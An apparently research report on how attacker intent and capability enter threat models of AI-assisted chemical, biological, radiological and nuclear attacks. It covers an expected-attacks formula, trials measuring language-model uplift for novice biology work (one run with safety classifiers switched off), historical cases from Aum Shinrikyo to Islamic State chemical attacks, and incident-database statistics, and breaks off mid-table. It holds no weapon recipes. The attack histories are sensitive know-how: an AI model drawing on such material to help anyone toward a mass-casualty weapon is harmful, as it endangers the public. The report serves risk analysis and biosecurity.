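# Intent and capability in threat models of AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks

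## What is a threat model, and where does intent enter it?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons do harm through toxic chemicals, disease-causing organisms and the toxins they make, radioactive material, or nuclear explosions. States built the large arsenals, but a small number of terrorist groups and individuals have also tried to get such weapons. AI developers and governments now test whether AI systems could make that easier. Most of these tests measure performance on a task, such as whether a model answers virology questions better than a virologist, or whether it enables beginners to finish a laboratory procedure they could not finish without it.

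Such a result alone is little help in predicting how many attacks will follow. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research institute GovAI, gives the example of a study finding that an AI system enables a further 10% of science graduates to synthesise an influenza virus. How much this would raise the chance of a major epidemic depends on things that a capability test does not measure: how many science graduates there are, how many of them would ever want to cause an epidemic, how long those few would keep trying, and what would happen if one of them succeeded.

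### The terms

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack, by what route, how likely they are to succeed, and what harm would result. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes threat modelling from the broader practice of risk modelling because a threat model implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no attacker. Chin classes CBRN risk as intentional misuse by people, so a CBRN threat model that leaves out the attacker's aims is incomplete.

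A threat actor is a person or group that might carry out an attack. This report is about non-state actors and discusses states only for comparison. A lone actor is an individual or very small group that no organisation or state directs. Righetti sets the limit at five people, who may share a terrorist organisation's ideology but don't take its orders. Righetti's report places better-funded groups with tens of trained scientists above lone actors, and world-class teams, probably backed by a state, at the top. Righetti focuses on lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

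Capability means the skill, money, materials and organisation that an attack requires. Intent is a settled aim to obtain and use a weapon, which is more than a passing interest, a threat or a hoax. Uplift is how much using an AI system increases an actor's chance of success, compared with tools already available, such as a search engine. Uplift is therefore a change in capability only. AI might also affect intent, and Righetti mentions that it could make bioterrorism more salient or strengthen an actor's motivation, but none of the capability thresholds in the report would detect that.

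In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) argue that more capability does not automatically lead to the development or use of these weapons, and that intent "remains a decisive factor". They drew their conclusions from a year of surveys, interviews and workshops with specialists because, as they acknowledge, there are few historical cases of AI being combined with such weapons. Their claim is therefore informed opinion about the future. Any hard evidence on intent has to come from the record of what violent people have already done.

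### The stages of intent

"Intent" covers at least five conditions, and a person can be in one without reaching the next:

1. willingness to kill;
2. mass-casualty intent, the aim of killing as many people as possible, as distinct from killing chosen targets or causing fear;
3. interest in a CBRN weapon as the means;
4. sustained pursuit of one, with money, time and risk committed to it;
5. use.

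Omar Mateen, one of Righetti's examples of a lone actor, shot dead 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The attack is strong evidence of the first two stages but no evidence of the third, since he used guns. Interest is equally weak evidence of pursuit. Righetti cites a Chechen separatist leader who threatened to acquire biological weapons from a Soviet laboratory unless Russia released political prisoners. Such a threat can serve its purpose without anyone pursuing a weapon. Those pursuing one weapon may also switch to another. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological agents such as anthrax, gave up, and turned to the nerve agent sarin.

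An attacker may also reach a later stage without passing through every earlier one. Whoever posted the anthrax letters of 2001 (the suspect is Bruce Ivins, a US government scientist) used a biological weapon, but a handful of letters is weak evidence of a wish to kill as many people as possible. Analysts will overstate mass-casualty intent if they count every CBRN incident as a sign of it, and will overstate the third stage if they count every mass murderer as a potential bioterrorist.

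Most people probably drop out even within the fourth stage. Righetti counts an attempt from about one month of effort and estimates that 32% of those who get that far would continue to three months, 16% to six months, 8% to a year and 4% to two years. These estimates have wide ranges (20–60% at three months, 1–20% at two years) and rest on indirect sources, including bomb plots, a dataset of lone attackers who mostly used firearms or explosives, a survey of experts and forecasters, and, as a sanity check, studies of how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. At twelve months, the case studies alone range from 5% to 45%. The exact figures therefore deserve little trust, but the steep fall is more believable because several quite different methods produce one. Righetti also gives a plausible reason for it, which is that an actor who gets stuck can switch to something easier, such as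 conventional explosives.

### The basic formula

Most quantitative threat models in this field rest on some version of one multiplication, repeated for each type of actor and then added up:

$$\text{expected attacks per year} = \sum_i N_i \times s_i \times r_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of people of type $i$ and $s_i$ is the share of them who could succeed if they tried, so $N_i \times s_i$ is the capable pool. The attempt rate, $r_i$, is the share of that pool who begin a serious effort in a given year. Multiplying each term by $H_i$, the average harm of an attack by that type of actor, gives expected harm per year.

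Righetti's own model has six factors and fits the same frame. It splits $s$ into success in the laboratory and success in everything around it, such as avoiding the police. It splits $H$ into the chance that a release grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti calls $r$ the "radicalization rate". Righetti also grades the public evidence for each factor, giving "high" for the number of people and "low" for the attempt rate, noting that experts disagree and that security agencies may hold private data.

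Base rates and reference classes help to estimate a quantity with so few past cases. A base rate is how often something has happened in the past, used as a starting point for estimating how often it will happen in the future. A reference class is a set of comparable past events, used when the event itself, such as a deliberately caused epidemic, has rarely or never happened. Both leave a lot to judgement, since someone has to decide which events are comparable.

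The attempt rate in the formula applies to capable people, so a rate for the general population cannot simply replace it. If capable people are more or less inclined to violence than others, the result changes in proportion. When AI makes more people capable, they may not behave like those who were capable before.

An example with invented round numbers shows how much hangs on this. None of the figures in the table is an estimate of anything.

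| Invented example | People | Share who could succeed | Capable pool | Attempt rate per year | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| Novices without AI | 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| Novices with AI | 10 million | 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.10 |

Without AI the total is 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years on average. With AI it is 0.11, or one about every nine years. If an attack kills 1,000 people, expected deaths rise from 20 a year to 110. The same capability test result is also compatible with two other outcomes, depending on how often people attempt attacks. If the 90,000 newly capable novices attempt at a tenth of the old rate, perhaps because people who never bothered to learn the skill are also less committed, they add 0.009 attacks a year instead of 0.09.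 The total is then 0.029, and expected deaths rise only to 29 a year. If instead everyone's attempt rate were a hundred times lower than in the first case, AI would still multiply the risk by five and a half, but from one attack in 5,000 years to one in about 900.

Intent also affects $s$, because someone who gives up after ten weeks is less likely to succeed than someone equally gifted who works for a year. Righetti therefore uses the estimates of persistence to set the laboratory success rate. Righetti infers that the success rate of science graduates as a whole would not rise much unless AI helped those who would otherwise stop after three to six months, and not just the rare persistent ones.

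### Why the type of weapon matters

A single attempt rate for "CBRN" would combine weapons that appeal to different people. A nuclear weapon has no small-scale use, so anyone who seriously seeks to detonate one has accepted mass casualties from the start. It also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which states produce and guard, and advice from an AI system does not supply either. Bajema and Zarka use the heading "Efficiency, Not Accessibility" for their outlook on nuclear weapons.

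Radioactive sources are far more common, because hospitals and industry use them. A radiological weapon contaminates the area where it is used and tends to cause more fear and disruption than death, so interest in one is weak evidence of intent to kill many people. Chemical weapons also act roughly where they are released, and can be used to poison one person or attack a crowd. Many of the chemicals involved have ordinary industrial uses, although states control trade in the most sensitive ones.

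The most important distinction is whether an attacker can limit who is harmed, and biological weapons fall on both sides of it. Toxins and non-contagious bacteria such as anthrax harm the people exposed to them, so an attacker can use them against a few people. A contagious pathogen can spread to people the attacker did not target, including the attacker's own family and supporters, and even a small release may spread widely. An actor willing to send anthrax by mail may therefore well refuse to start an epidemic. Righetti accordingly models only outbreaks of a transmissible pathogen that cause more than 10,000 deaths and leaves anthrax to a separate analysis. Contagious pathogens also require no enriched or mined material, so skill is a larger part of the barrier, which is one reason so much AI testing concerns biology.

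### What the laboratory trial measured

The best direct evidence on uplift for beginners concerns only $s$. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five people without them (6.6%).

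That difference is not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because few people in either group succeeded, the ratio of the two groups' success rates (0.79) has a wide 95% interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. After seeing the data, they also pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which also includes no effect. People with the models did get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

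On computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). A threat model that took its uplift figure from question-and-answer tests would start from a much larger number than one that used laboratory results.

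The laboratory figure is also becoming outdated. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the people who ran the trial wrote that four new frontier models came out while it was under way, and proposed a new trial roughly every six months. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that the failure came partly from wrong advice of a kind that 2026 models no longer give. A repeat with 2026 models could well find more uplift, but how much more is unknown.

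The design also held motivation roughly constant. The organisers paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. They had a stocked laboratory and no reason to hide. An attacker would have to stay motivated, obtain the equipment and keep the work secret. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result either as proof that novices could run a complete project or as an estimate of the worst case.

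In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of the group with AI succeeded, against 5% of the group without it. The median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in skill a little more than doubled the forecast risk. The survey doesn't show how much of that difference comes from forecasters discounting the risk for missing intent, because "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which would happen at much the same rate however skilled the novices became, and the answers don't separate accidents from attacks.

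## Who has sought these weapons, and what did they want?

Most of what researchers know about intent comes from fewer than ten cases, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. In a few, the people responsible confessed or were convicted, while others rest on intelligence reports or on what police said when they made an arrest. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a catalogue of illicit uses of biological agents since 1900, Carus (1998) tries to separate allegations that ended in a conviction from those that didn't. Motives need at least as much care, because a group may boast about weapons it doesn't have, and a former member may shift the blame to a leader.

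### The Rajneeshees

The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, set up a commune in Wasco County, Oregon, in the early 1980s. As the commune grew, the county commission began to refuse it land-use permits, according to Today I Found Out's *That Time an Oregon Free-Love Cult Launched the Largest Bioterror Attack*, a popular history article. The group took over the nearby town of Antelope by outvoting its 75 residents, then tried to win the county election of November 1984. It didn't have enough voters of its own, so a few of its leaders planned to make other people too ill to vote.

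They tested the idea that September by contaminating restaurant salad bars with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, a teaching resource on biological weapons, reports that about 750 people fell ill, 45 of whom were hospitalized. Nobody died. The weapon suited the aim, since the plotters needed people to be ill for a few days and nobody to suspect a crime. Public health investigators at first mistook the outbreak for an accident.

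No larger attack followed. County officials tightened their checks on new voters, and the group gave up on the election. The crime came to light in 1985, when Rajneesh fell out with his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, and publicly accused her. Sheela and another leader went to prison. Much of the inside story comes from what two insiders, including the commune's former mayor, told the authorities that year. It's still unclear how much Rajneesh knew. The University of Oregon's *Apocalypse Here* recounts that a reporter later asked Oregon's attorney general whether Rajneesh had approved. He replied that the guru's philosophy was "not incompatible with poisoning", which is weak evidence of what Rajneesh ordered.

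Some of the same leaders plotted to shoot the US attorney for Oregon. So they were willing to kill, but they used the biological agent for a different purpose.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the group's weapons work and includes new information from key insiders. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) summarises what that research found about the biological programme, including information from men on death row.

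The founder, Shoko Asahara, had predicted an apocalypse since 1985. At first he taught that he and his followers would avert it, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek traces this last change to Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. After that humiliation, Asahara ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin.

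Asahara first became interested in the toxin when he was planning to kill one man, a lawyer who represented the families of cult members, and asked his disciples to name the most potent poison. Members killed the lawyer, his wife and their infant son by other means. The group's violence had begun as a cover-up. Fair Observer, a news and opinion website, describes how the leaders secretly burned the body of a follower who died by accident during a ritual in 1988, and how Asahara had a disciple killed when he threatened to tell the police. Bleek argues that these first crimes made later ones easier and made it hard for the dozen or so people in the inner circle to leave.

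Aum's attacks had the same mixture of aims. In 1990 it tried to spread its toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land case against Aum, and killed eight people. That winter they attacked individual enemies with another nerve agent, VX, and killed a man whom Asahara suspected of spying. In March 1995 they attacked Tokyo subway trains that ran through the government district, two days after Asahara learned of a likely police raid. He probably ordered the attack to cause chaos and avert the raid, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Sources put the deaths at 13 or 14. This report uses 14, which includes a woman who died in 2020 after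 25 years as an invalid.

Aum's apocalyptic belief was more than talk. A group that only wanted to murder its critics would have had no reason to attack an airport, or to build a plant to make far more sarin than it ever used. But nobody could have predicted from its doctrine alone when Aum would attack, or whom. Its two deadliest attacks each had a practical purpose of the kind an ordinary criminal gang might have.

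Aum's biological programme is not known to have harmed anyone, and several members who accidentally exposed themselves to its products stayed well. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained a harmful strain of either of the two organisms it worked on seriously. If it had, it would probably have failed at one of several later steps. The programme failed even though Aum was willing to spend millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons, the head of the biological work had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Its members lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get from doing a job rather than reading about it. Aum's leaders were also erratic, spending time on plasma guns and earthquake machines and buying land in Australia to look for uranium.

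Aum still kept up its efforts, with breaks, for about five years, much longer than Righetti expects nearly all lone actors to last. This is partly because an organisation can assign people to the work and punish those who leave. Arrests over an unrelated land fraud frightened the group into dismantling its facilities in 1990, but it returned to biology in 1992. The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. The failures led Asahara to decide that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

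The police stopped Aum only after the subway attack. They had visited a cult building in 1993 after neighbours complained of a smell, and had taken samples, but nobody tested the samples until 1995. Japan executed Asahara in 2018.

### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda clearly wanted to kill large numbers of people, since it killed almost 3,000 on 11 September 2001, but writers disagree about what it wanted chemical, biological or nuclear weapons for.

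*Does Intent Equal Capability?* (Salama and Hansell, 2005) dates Osama bin Laden's interest in these weapons to about 1994, when he lived in Sudan, and describes a debate in al-Qaeda's ruling council after 1998. The leaders expected an American attack on Afghanistan, where they were based, and at first wanted the weapons as a deterrent. Their most ambitious idea was to hide atomic weapons in the United States, ready for retaliation. Some council members thought such weapons were an empty threat that no rational leader would carry out. Others thought anything al-Qaeda could get would be too weak to matter strategically. A third faction wanted them anyway, to make up for the group's small numbers and poor arms. All of them agreed to keep calling the weapons "weapons of mass destruction", whatever they could do, because the phrase frightened enemies and impressed supporters.

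A report from Harvard's Belfer Center interprets the same years differently, arguing that al-Qaeda probably meant to use these weapons in the United States, in the campaign it knew would follow 9/11. The report also argues that anthrax was another way to achieve the effect of a nuclear bomb if al-Qaeda couldn't get one. Both accounts could be right about different people or different months. The Belfer Center's interpretation draws on the timing and nature of the work, which is usually better evidence of a group's intent than its leaders' statements. But work to develop a weapon looks much the same whether the weapon is meant for deterrence or a first strike.

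Al-Qaeda did not get far with any of these weapons. Bin Laden met a sympathetic Pakistani nuclear scientist, but the nuclear effort never went beyond talk, according to *Reevaluating Al-Qa'ida's Weapons of Mass Destruction Capabilities*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The anthrax project was more serious. Bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ran it himself, and the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that a Malaysian recruit with a scientific education had spent several months on it near Kandahar. Salama and Hansell found evidence of crude chemical experiments on animals, but no evidence that the group could have used the results in an attack. Journalists who searched one camp found manuals downloaded from the websites of American right-wing groups. Salama and Hansell also warn that most of the reports about al-Qaeda and these weapons are uncorroborated.

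Al-Qaeda's most successful conventional attack, on September 11, 2001, prompted the American-led invasion of Afghanistan late that year. The invasion ended the group's work on unconventional weapons by taking away the territory where it was developing them, and many of the senior people were soon dead or in custody.

In May 2003 a young Saudi cleric, Nasir bin Hamid al-Fahd, issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, permitting the use of weapons of mass destruction against the United States. His 25-page treatise argued that Muslims could repay America in kind for the deaths of nearly 10 million Muslims, a figure he took from others, even if the attack killed other Muslims. Salama and Hansell call the ruling a landmark. They think that bin Laden probably asked for it and that al-Qaeda had by then shifted its aim from deterrence to a first strike. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy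 After the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* adds that the group had learned from 9/11 to justify such an attack before carrying it out.

The fatwa is weak evidence that al-Qaeda intends a CBRN attack, although Stenersen, a historian of the network, observes that writers often use it to show clear intent. Al-Fahd was a scholar and not a commander, bin Laden's part in the ruling is an inference, and the text appeared about a year and a half after the group lost its laboratories. The fatwa did remove one possible reason for holding back. The terrorism researcher Brynjar Lia has similar doubts about a later treatise by al-Zawahiri. He told RFE/RL's *Do we "get" Al-Qaeda and its goals?* that al-Zawahiri wrote it during a public-relations crisis over the killing of Muslims, and that it adds little to what outsiders know about al-Qaeda's plans for CBRN weapons.

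Harmouch (2026) relies on the same kind of evidence, arguing that a new wave of doctrinal statements and internal publications signals renewed intent among al-Qaeda's senior leaders. If so, they have returned to the third stage of intent, interest in the weapon. Statements alone can't show that they have reached the fourth, sustained pursuit, particularly since the group's leaders once agreed to exaggerate.

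### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Many people suspected al-Qaeda, because the letters came so soon after 9/11 and carried slogans such as "Death to America".

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. Its case was circumstantial. Investigators traced the spores to a flask he kept, found that he had worked unusual hours alone in the laboratory before the letters went out, and believed that he had tried to mislead them. Ivins had spent much of his career on an anthrax vaccine whose future was in doubt, and investigators proposed that he wanted an anthrax scare to make it seem necessary. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the case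 against him. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's account of where the spores came from but could not prove it by itself.

Whoever sent the 2001 anthrax letters does not seem to have wanted to kill as many people as possible. The first letters told the reader to take penicillin, and the later ones said they contained anthrax. Someone seeking the most deaths would have had good reason to leave out these warnings, since early treatment saves lives. The letters also stopped while the sender was still free. The sender had real anthrax but used it much as a hoaxer would, to frighten people. Hoaxers had already shown how much fear the word alone could cause. Tucker's *Toxic Terror* (2000), a collection of case studies, reports that the FBI recorded more than 150 anthrax hoaxes in 1998, after a single one in 1997.

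If the FBI was right, this is also the only case here in which a fully trained professional with legitimate access used a biological weapon. He would have been the most skilled person in any of these cases, with one of the narrowest aims.

### Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State

The Jordanian militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi was interested in chemical weapons as early as 1999, according to *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017). In April 2004 Jordan announced that it had stopped a plot by his network to attack the intelligence service's headquarters in Amman with truck bombs and up to 20 tons of industrial chemicals. Strack describes the aim as mass civilian casualties. Al-Zarqawi denied that the plot involved chemical weapons. He said he had no such bomb but would not hesitate to use one on Israeli cities if he did, which is a clear statement of mass-casualty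 intent.

His network became al-Qaeda in Iraq. Between October 2006 and June 2007, after his death, it carried out about 20 attacks with car bombs that also contained chlorine, many of them in markets and residential areas. One exposed as many as 300 civilians to the gas, but the explosives caused nearly all the deaths in these attacks. The gas frightened people, and the group had a ready supply because Iraq used chlorine to treat its water.

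Explanations for the end of the campaign differ. Strack attributes it to the arrest of a key leader. *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, 2018) suggests that the Iraqi government may have cut off the supply, or that the surge of American troops and the revolt of local tribes left the group less room to operate. None of these explanations implies that the attackers had changed their minds about chemical weapons.

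The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, got further. After it captured Mosul in 2014, it had laboratories, industrial chemicals and a territory to work in, and by the summer of 2015 it was using mustard agent it had made itself. Aum was the only non-state group that had previously produced a chemical warfare agent in any useful quantity. Strack lists 76 chemical attacks over three years, many of them unverified, while Binder and colleagues count about 37. Few people died by either count. Binder and colleagues found good evidence of only one death from mustard agent, that of a child in the Syrian town of Marea, and 39 injuries.

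The Islamic State used its chemical weapons almost entirely for military purposes. It fired them at Kurdish and Iraqi forces or placed them where they would slow an advance, and soldiers who had to put on masks or withdraw lost time even when nobody was hurt. Fear of the weapons probably mattered more than their physical effects, since many Iraqis remembered Saddam Hussein's gas attacks. Concern for civilians can't explain why the group used chemicals so narrowly, because it murdered civilians in large numbers and filmed itself doing it.

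Binder and colleagues went through more than 80 issues of the group's magazines and weekly newspaper and found no mention of chemical weapons in any issue published within about a week of 16 known attacks, even though the same publications celebrated minor skirmishes and showed off the group's armed drones. The leaders may have found the results disappointing or feared that their own supporters would be disgusted, or the programme may have been a pet project of a few people. Binder and colleagues can't tell which, but they conclude that the leadership as a whole did not clearly back the effort.

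Not every group with the ability and a religious justification used chemical weapons even this much. *Islamic State and Al-Nusra* (Chapman, 2017) compared the Islamic State with al-Nusra, another jihadist group in Syria, and found that both could carry out basic chemical attacks and had the same justifications for them, but their patterns of use differed.

In February 2016 American special forces captured a leading figure in the Islamic State's chemical weapons programme. He gave his interrogators names and locations, and air strikes followed. The group had lost Mosul by mid-2017, and Strack found no recorded chemical attacks in the months after that. He also notes that small drones had partly replaced chemical weapons, because they harassed and frightened soldiers just as well, cost less and didn't need scarce specialists. He thinks the group probably still wanted chemical weapons and kept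 some of its expertise.

In the one known attempt to export that expertise, a controller in Syria directed two brothers in Sydney to build a device that would release a toxic gas. They had turned to gas after failing to get a bomb onto a passenger plane. Australian police arrested them in July 2017 and said they were a long way from a working device. Binder and colleagues read the plot as improvisation by one handler rather than a change in the organisation's strategy. The order of events supports this reading, because the plotters wanted to kill people and changed weapons when their first plan failed.

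### Three ricin plots

Would-be poisoners' interest in ricin, a toxin from castor beans, is out of proportion to the harm they have done with it. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, and small groups have mostly failed to turn it into a weapon.

In January 2003 British police raided a flat in Wood Green, north London, and announced that they had found traces of ricin. The field test was wrong, and laboratory tests found no ricin. The instructions in the flat came from the internet, not from a training camp in Afghanistan as investigators had suspected. In April 2005 a jury acquitted four of the defendants and convicted only Kamel Bourgass, an Algerian who was already in prison for murdering a police officer. Salama and Hansell conclude that he planned to poison people in London but was far from able to do it. For more than two years, however, the public record appeared to show that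 an al-Qaeda cell had made ricin.

The Cologne case of June 2018 was more substantial. After a tip from a foreign intelligence service, German police arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian supporter of the Islamic State who had earlier tried and failed to join the group in Syria. He had made a small amount of ricin at home. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf found that he wanted to kill many people and sentenced him to ten years in prison for preparing an attack on a crowd.

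In 2025, authorities in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they linked to Islamic State Khorasan, the group's Afghan branch. They said he was carrying material suitable for making ricin. A doctor has more relevant education than Bourgass had, but the arrest came before any attack. A police accusation is also weaker evidence of an aim than a court verdict like the one in Düsseldorf, and the false alarm in London is a good reason to distinguish between them.

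### The cases by stage of intent

The table places each actor by what it wanted from the weapon and how far it went.

| Actor | Aim | Stage reached | Deaths from the agent | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Keep voters at home | Use | None | Gave up on the election |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–95 | Hasten the apocalypse, kill enemies, avert a police raid | Use | At least 23, all from chemical agents | Arrests |
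| Al-Qaeda, to 2001 | Deterrence or mass killing (disputed) | Pursuit | None | Invasion of Afghanistan |
| Sender of the anthrax letters, 2001 | Alarm, perhaps to save a vaccine programme | Use | 5 | Sender stopped |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–07 | Kill and frighten civilians | Use | Few if any | Arrests, lost supplies or military pressure |
| Islamic State, 2014–17 | Slow and frighten enemy troops | Use | A handful confirmed | Air strikes, loss of Mosul |
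| Ricin plotters in London, Cologne and Gujarat | Poisoning; in Cologne, a crowd | Pursuit | None | Arrests |

Aum, al-Qaeda's leaders, al-Zarqawi and the Cologne plotter all plausibly wanted mass death, but the kind of evidence differs between them. Al-Qaeda proved with aeroplanes that it would kill thousands, but it is uncertain how much it cared about using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to do so. One of its strategists, Abu Musab al-Suri, later complained that bin Laden should have used weapons of mass destruction on 9/11. Aum was certainly committed to such weapons, though it is unclear how many of its attacks were meant to kill as many people as possible.

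The Rajneeshees and the sender of the anthrax letters wanted a limited effect. The Islamic State was similar to them in what it used chemicals for, but similar to al-Qaeda in its willingness to kill on a large scale. A single score for its intent in a threat model would hide that difference.

Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all had money, people and a place to work, but fell far short of causing mass casualties. Aum's biologists lacked practical skill and patience. Al-Qaeda lost its base before its anthrax work produced anything usable. The Islamic State made a banned chemical agent, but it was of low quality, and the group lost its specialists and territory to a military campaign. Better technical advice might have helped Aum, but it would not have protected al-Qaeda's laboratory from an invasion or the Islamic State's from air strikes.

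No one in the table released a contagious pathogen. Aum's two main biological agents, botulinum toxin and anthrax, are not contagious. Some of its members travelled to Zaire in 1992, reportedly to look for Ebola, and apparently came back without it. Reports that al-Qaeda sought plague or Ebola are uncorroborated. Any estimate of the attempt rate for attacks with contagious pathogens therefore has to start from a few suspected cases, none of them confirmed.

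## How often has anyone tried?

Well-known cases are a poor guide to frequency, because the attacks people remember are mostly the ones that worked. Researchers have therefore tried to list every known case, including failed plots. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains one of the largest public lists, the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes an edition with 593 events from 1990 to mid-2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, in which the chemical, biological or radioactive agents killed at least 546 people. The database was last updated on 31 December 2024, according to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, so it omits later cases such as the Gujarat ricin arrest.

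### How researchers build the database

An event qualifies if somebody acted deliberately, if it involved actual, planned or threatened violence, and if no state directed the people responsible. It also needs an ideological motive, or at least a plausible one, so a man who poisons his wife for her money doesn't count.

Coders then place each event on a scale from plot to possession of a weapon to use. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) explains that "plot" covers everything from a group that only discussed an agent to one that tried to get it and failed. The category therefore mixes passing interest with sustained pursuit. An event counts as a threat only if the person has a weapon, which excludes hoaxes. Without that rule, the roughly 150 anthrax hoaxes the FBI recorded in 1998 alone would have made the database a quarter larger.

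The only evidence for many recorded events is a few news stories, some of which are wrong. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, most earlier lists treated all sources as equally reliable and did little to check whether an event had happened. In *Speaking Truth to Sources*, Ackerman and Pinson (2016) describe the grading system they designed for an early version of the database, which covered 449 incidents from 1990 to 2010. Coders rated every source for objectivity and competence, then counted the independent sources that reported each event, ignoring any with a low rating on either measure. Two articles from the same newspaper counted as one source, and two outlets with the same bias did not count as independent. A separate rating covered doubts that better reporting can't settle. In one case, everyone agreed that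 dozens of people had died of a disease, but nobody could establish whether the outbreak was natural or an attack.

The grades made a real difference to the results. When Ackerman and Pinson kept only the best-supported cases, the share of cases with an arrest changed by 13 percentage points. In Russia and Eastern Europe, the number of cases in which someone supposedly had a weapon more than doubled when they included the weaker cases. They also warn that governments may hide terrorism to protect their reputation, or exaggerate it to justify a crackdown. That's a reason for caution about 1998, when the Chinese government reported 22 events and blamed them all on a single group. Nearly all were attacks, and those attacks make up more than 7% of the attacks in Binder's edition.

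### Weapons and deaths

Chemical agents feature in 77% of the events and 84% of the attacks. Biological agents feature in 22% of the events but only 28 of the attacks (10%). About half of the biological events involved a toxin. There has been no recorded attack or attempted attack with any other kind of biological agent since 2011. Radioactive material appears in about 10% of events and at most about ten attacks, the last in 2009. In 3% of events, people tried to get nuclear material.

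Biological agents make up a smaller share of attacks than of plots. This might be because they are harder to obtain and use, or because the people who talk about them are less serious than those who talk about chlorine, and the figures fit both explanations.

Most of the attacks killed nobody. The agent is known to have caused at least one death in 65 of the 284 attacks, or 23%. These agents are known to have killed 546 people in over three decades, not counting people killed by the explosives in attacks such as the chlorine truck bombings in Iraq. The attacks also injured at least 5,845 people. The true figures are probably higher, because the number of deaths is unknown for 28 attacks. For comparison, the 9/11 hijackers killed more than five times as many people as the 546 known to have died from these agents.

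CBRN attacks are also a tiny share of terrorism. *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgents' use of CBRN weapons, reports that 433 of the 181,691 incidents (0.24%) in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2017 involved them. The database leaves out most plots, so this comparison covers only attacks.

The attacks were also spread unevenly over time. Apart from the Chinese reports of 1998, Binder traces the main surges to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of attacks took place during an active insurgency, and since 2021 every recorded attack has been in Russia or Ukraine. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any kind. Using the long-run average to predict attacks by individuals in a country at peace would therefore mean relying heavily on data about armed groups in wars.

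### How individuals compare with groups

Righetti uses a slightly earlier edition, with 581 recorded attempts to obtain a weapon, and counts 263 of them as successful.

| Attempts | Number | Successful | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
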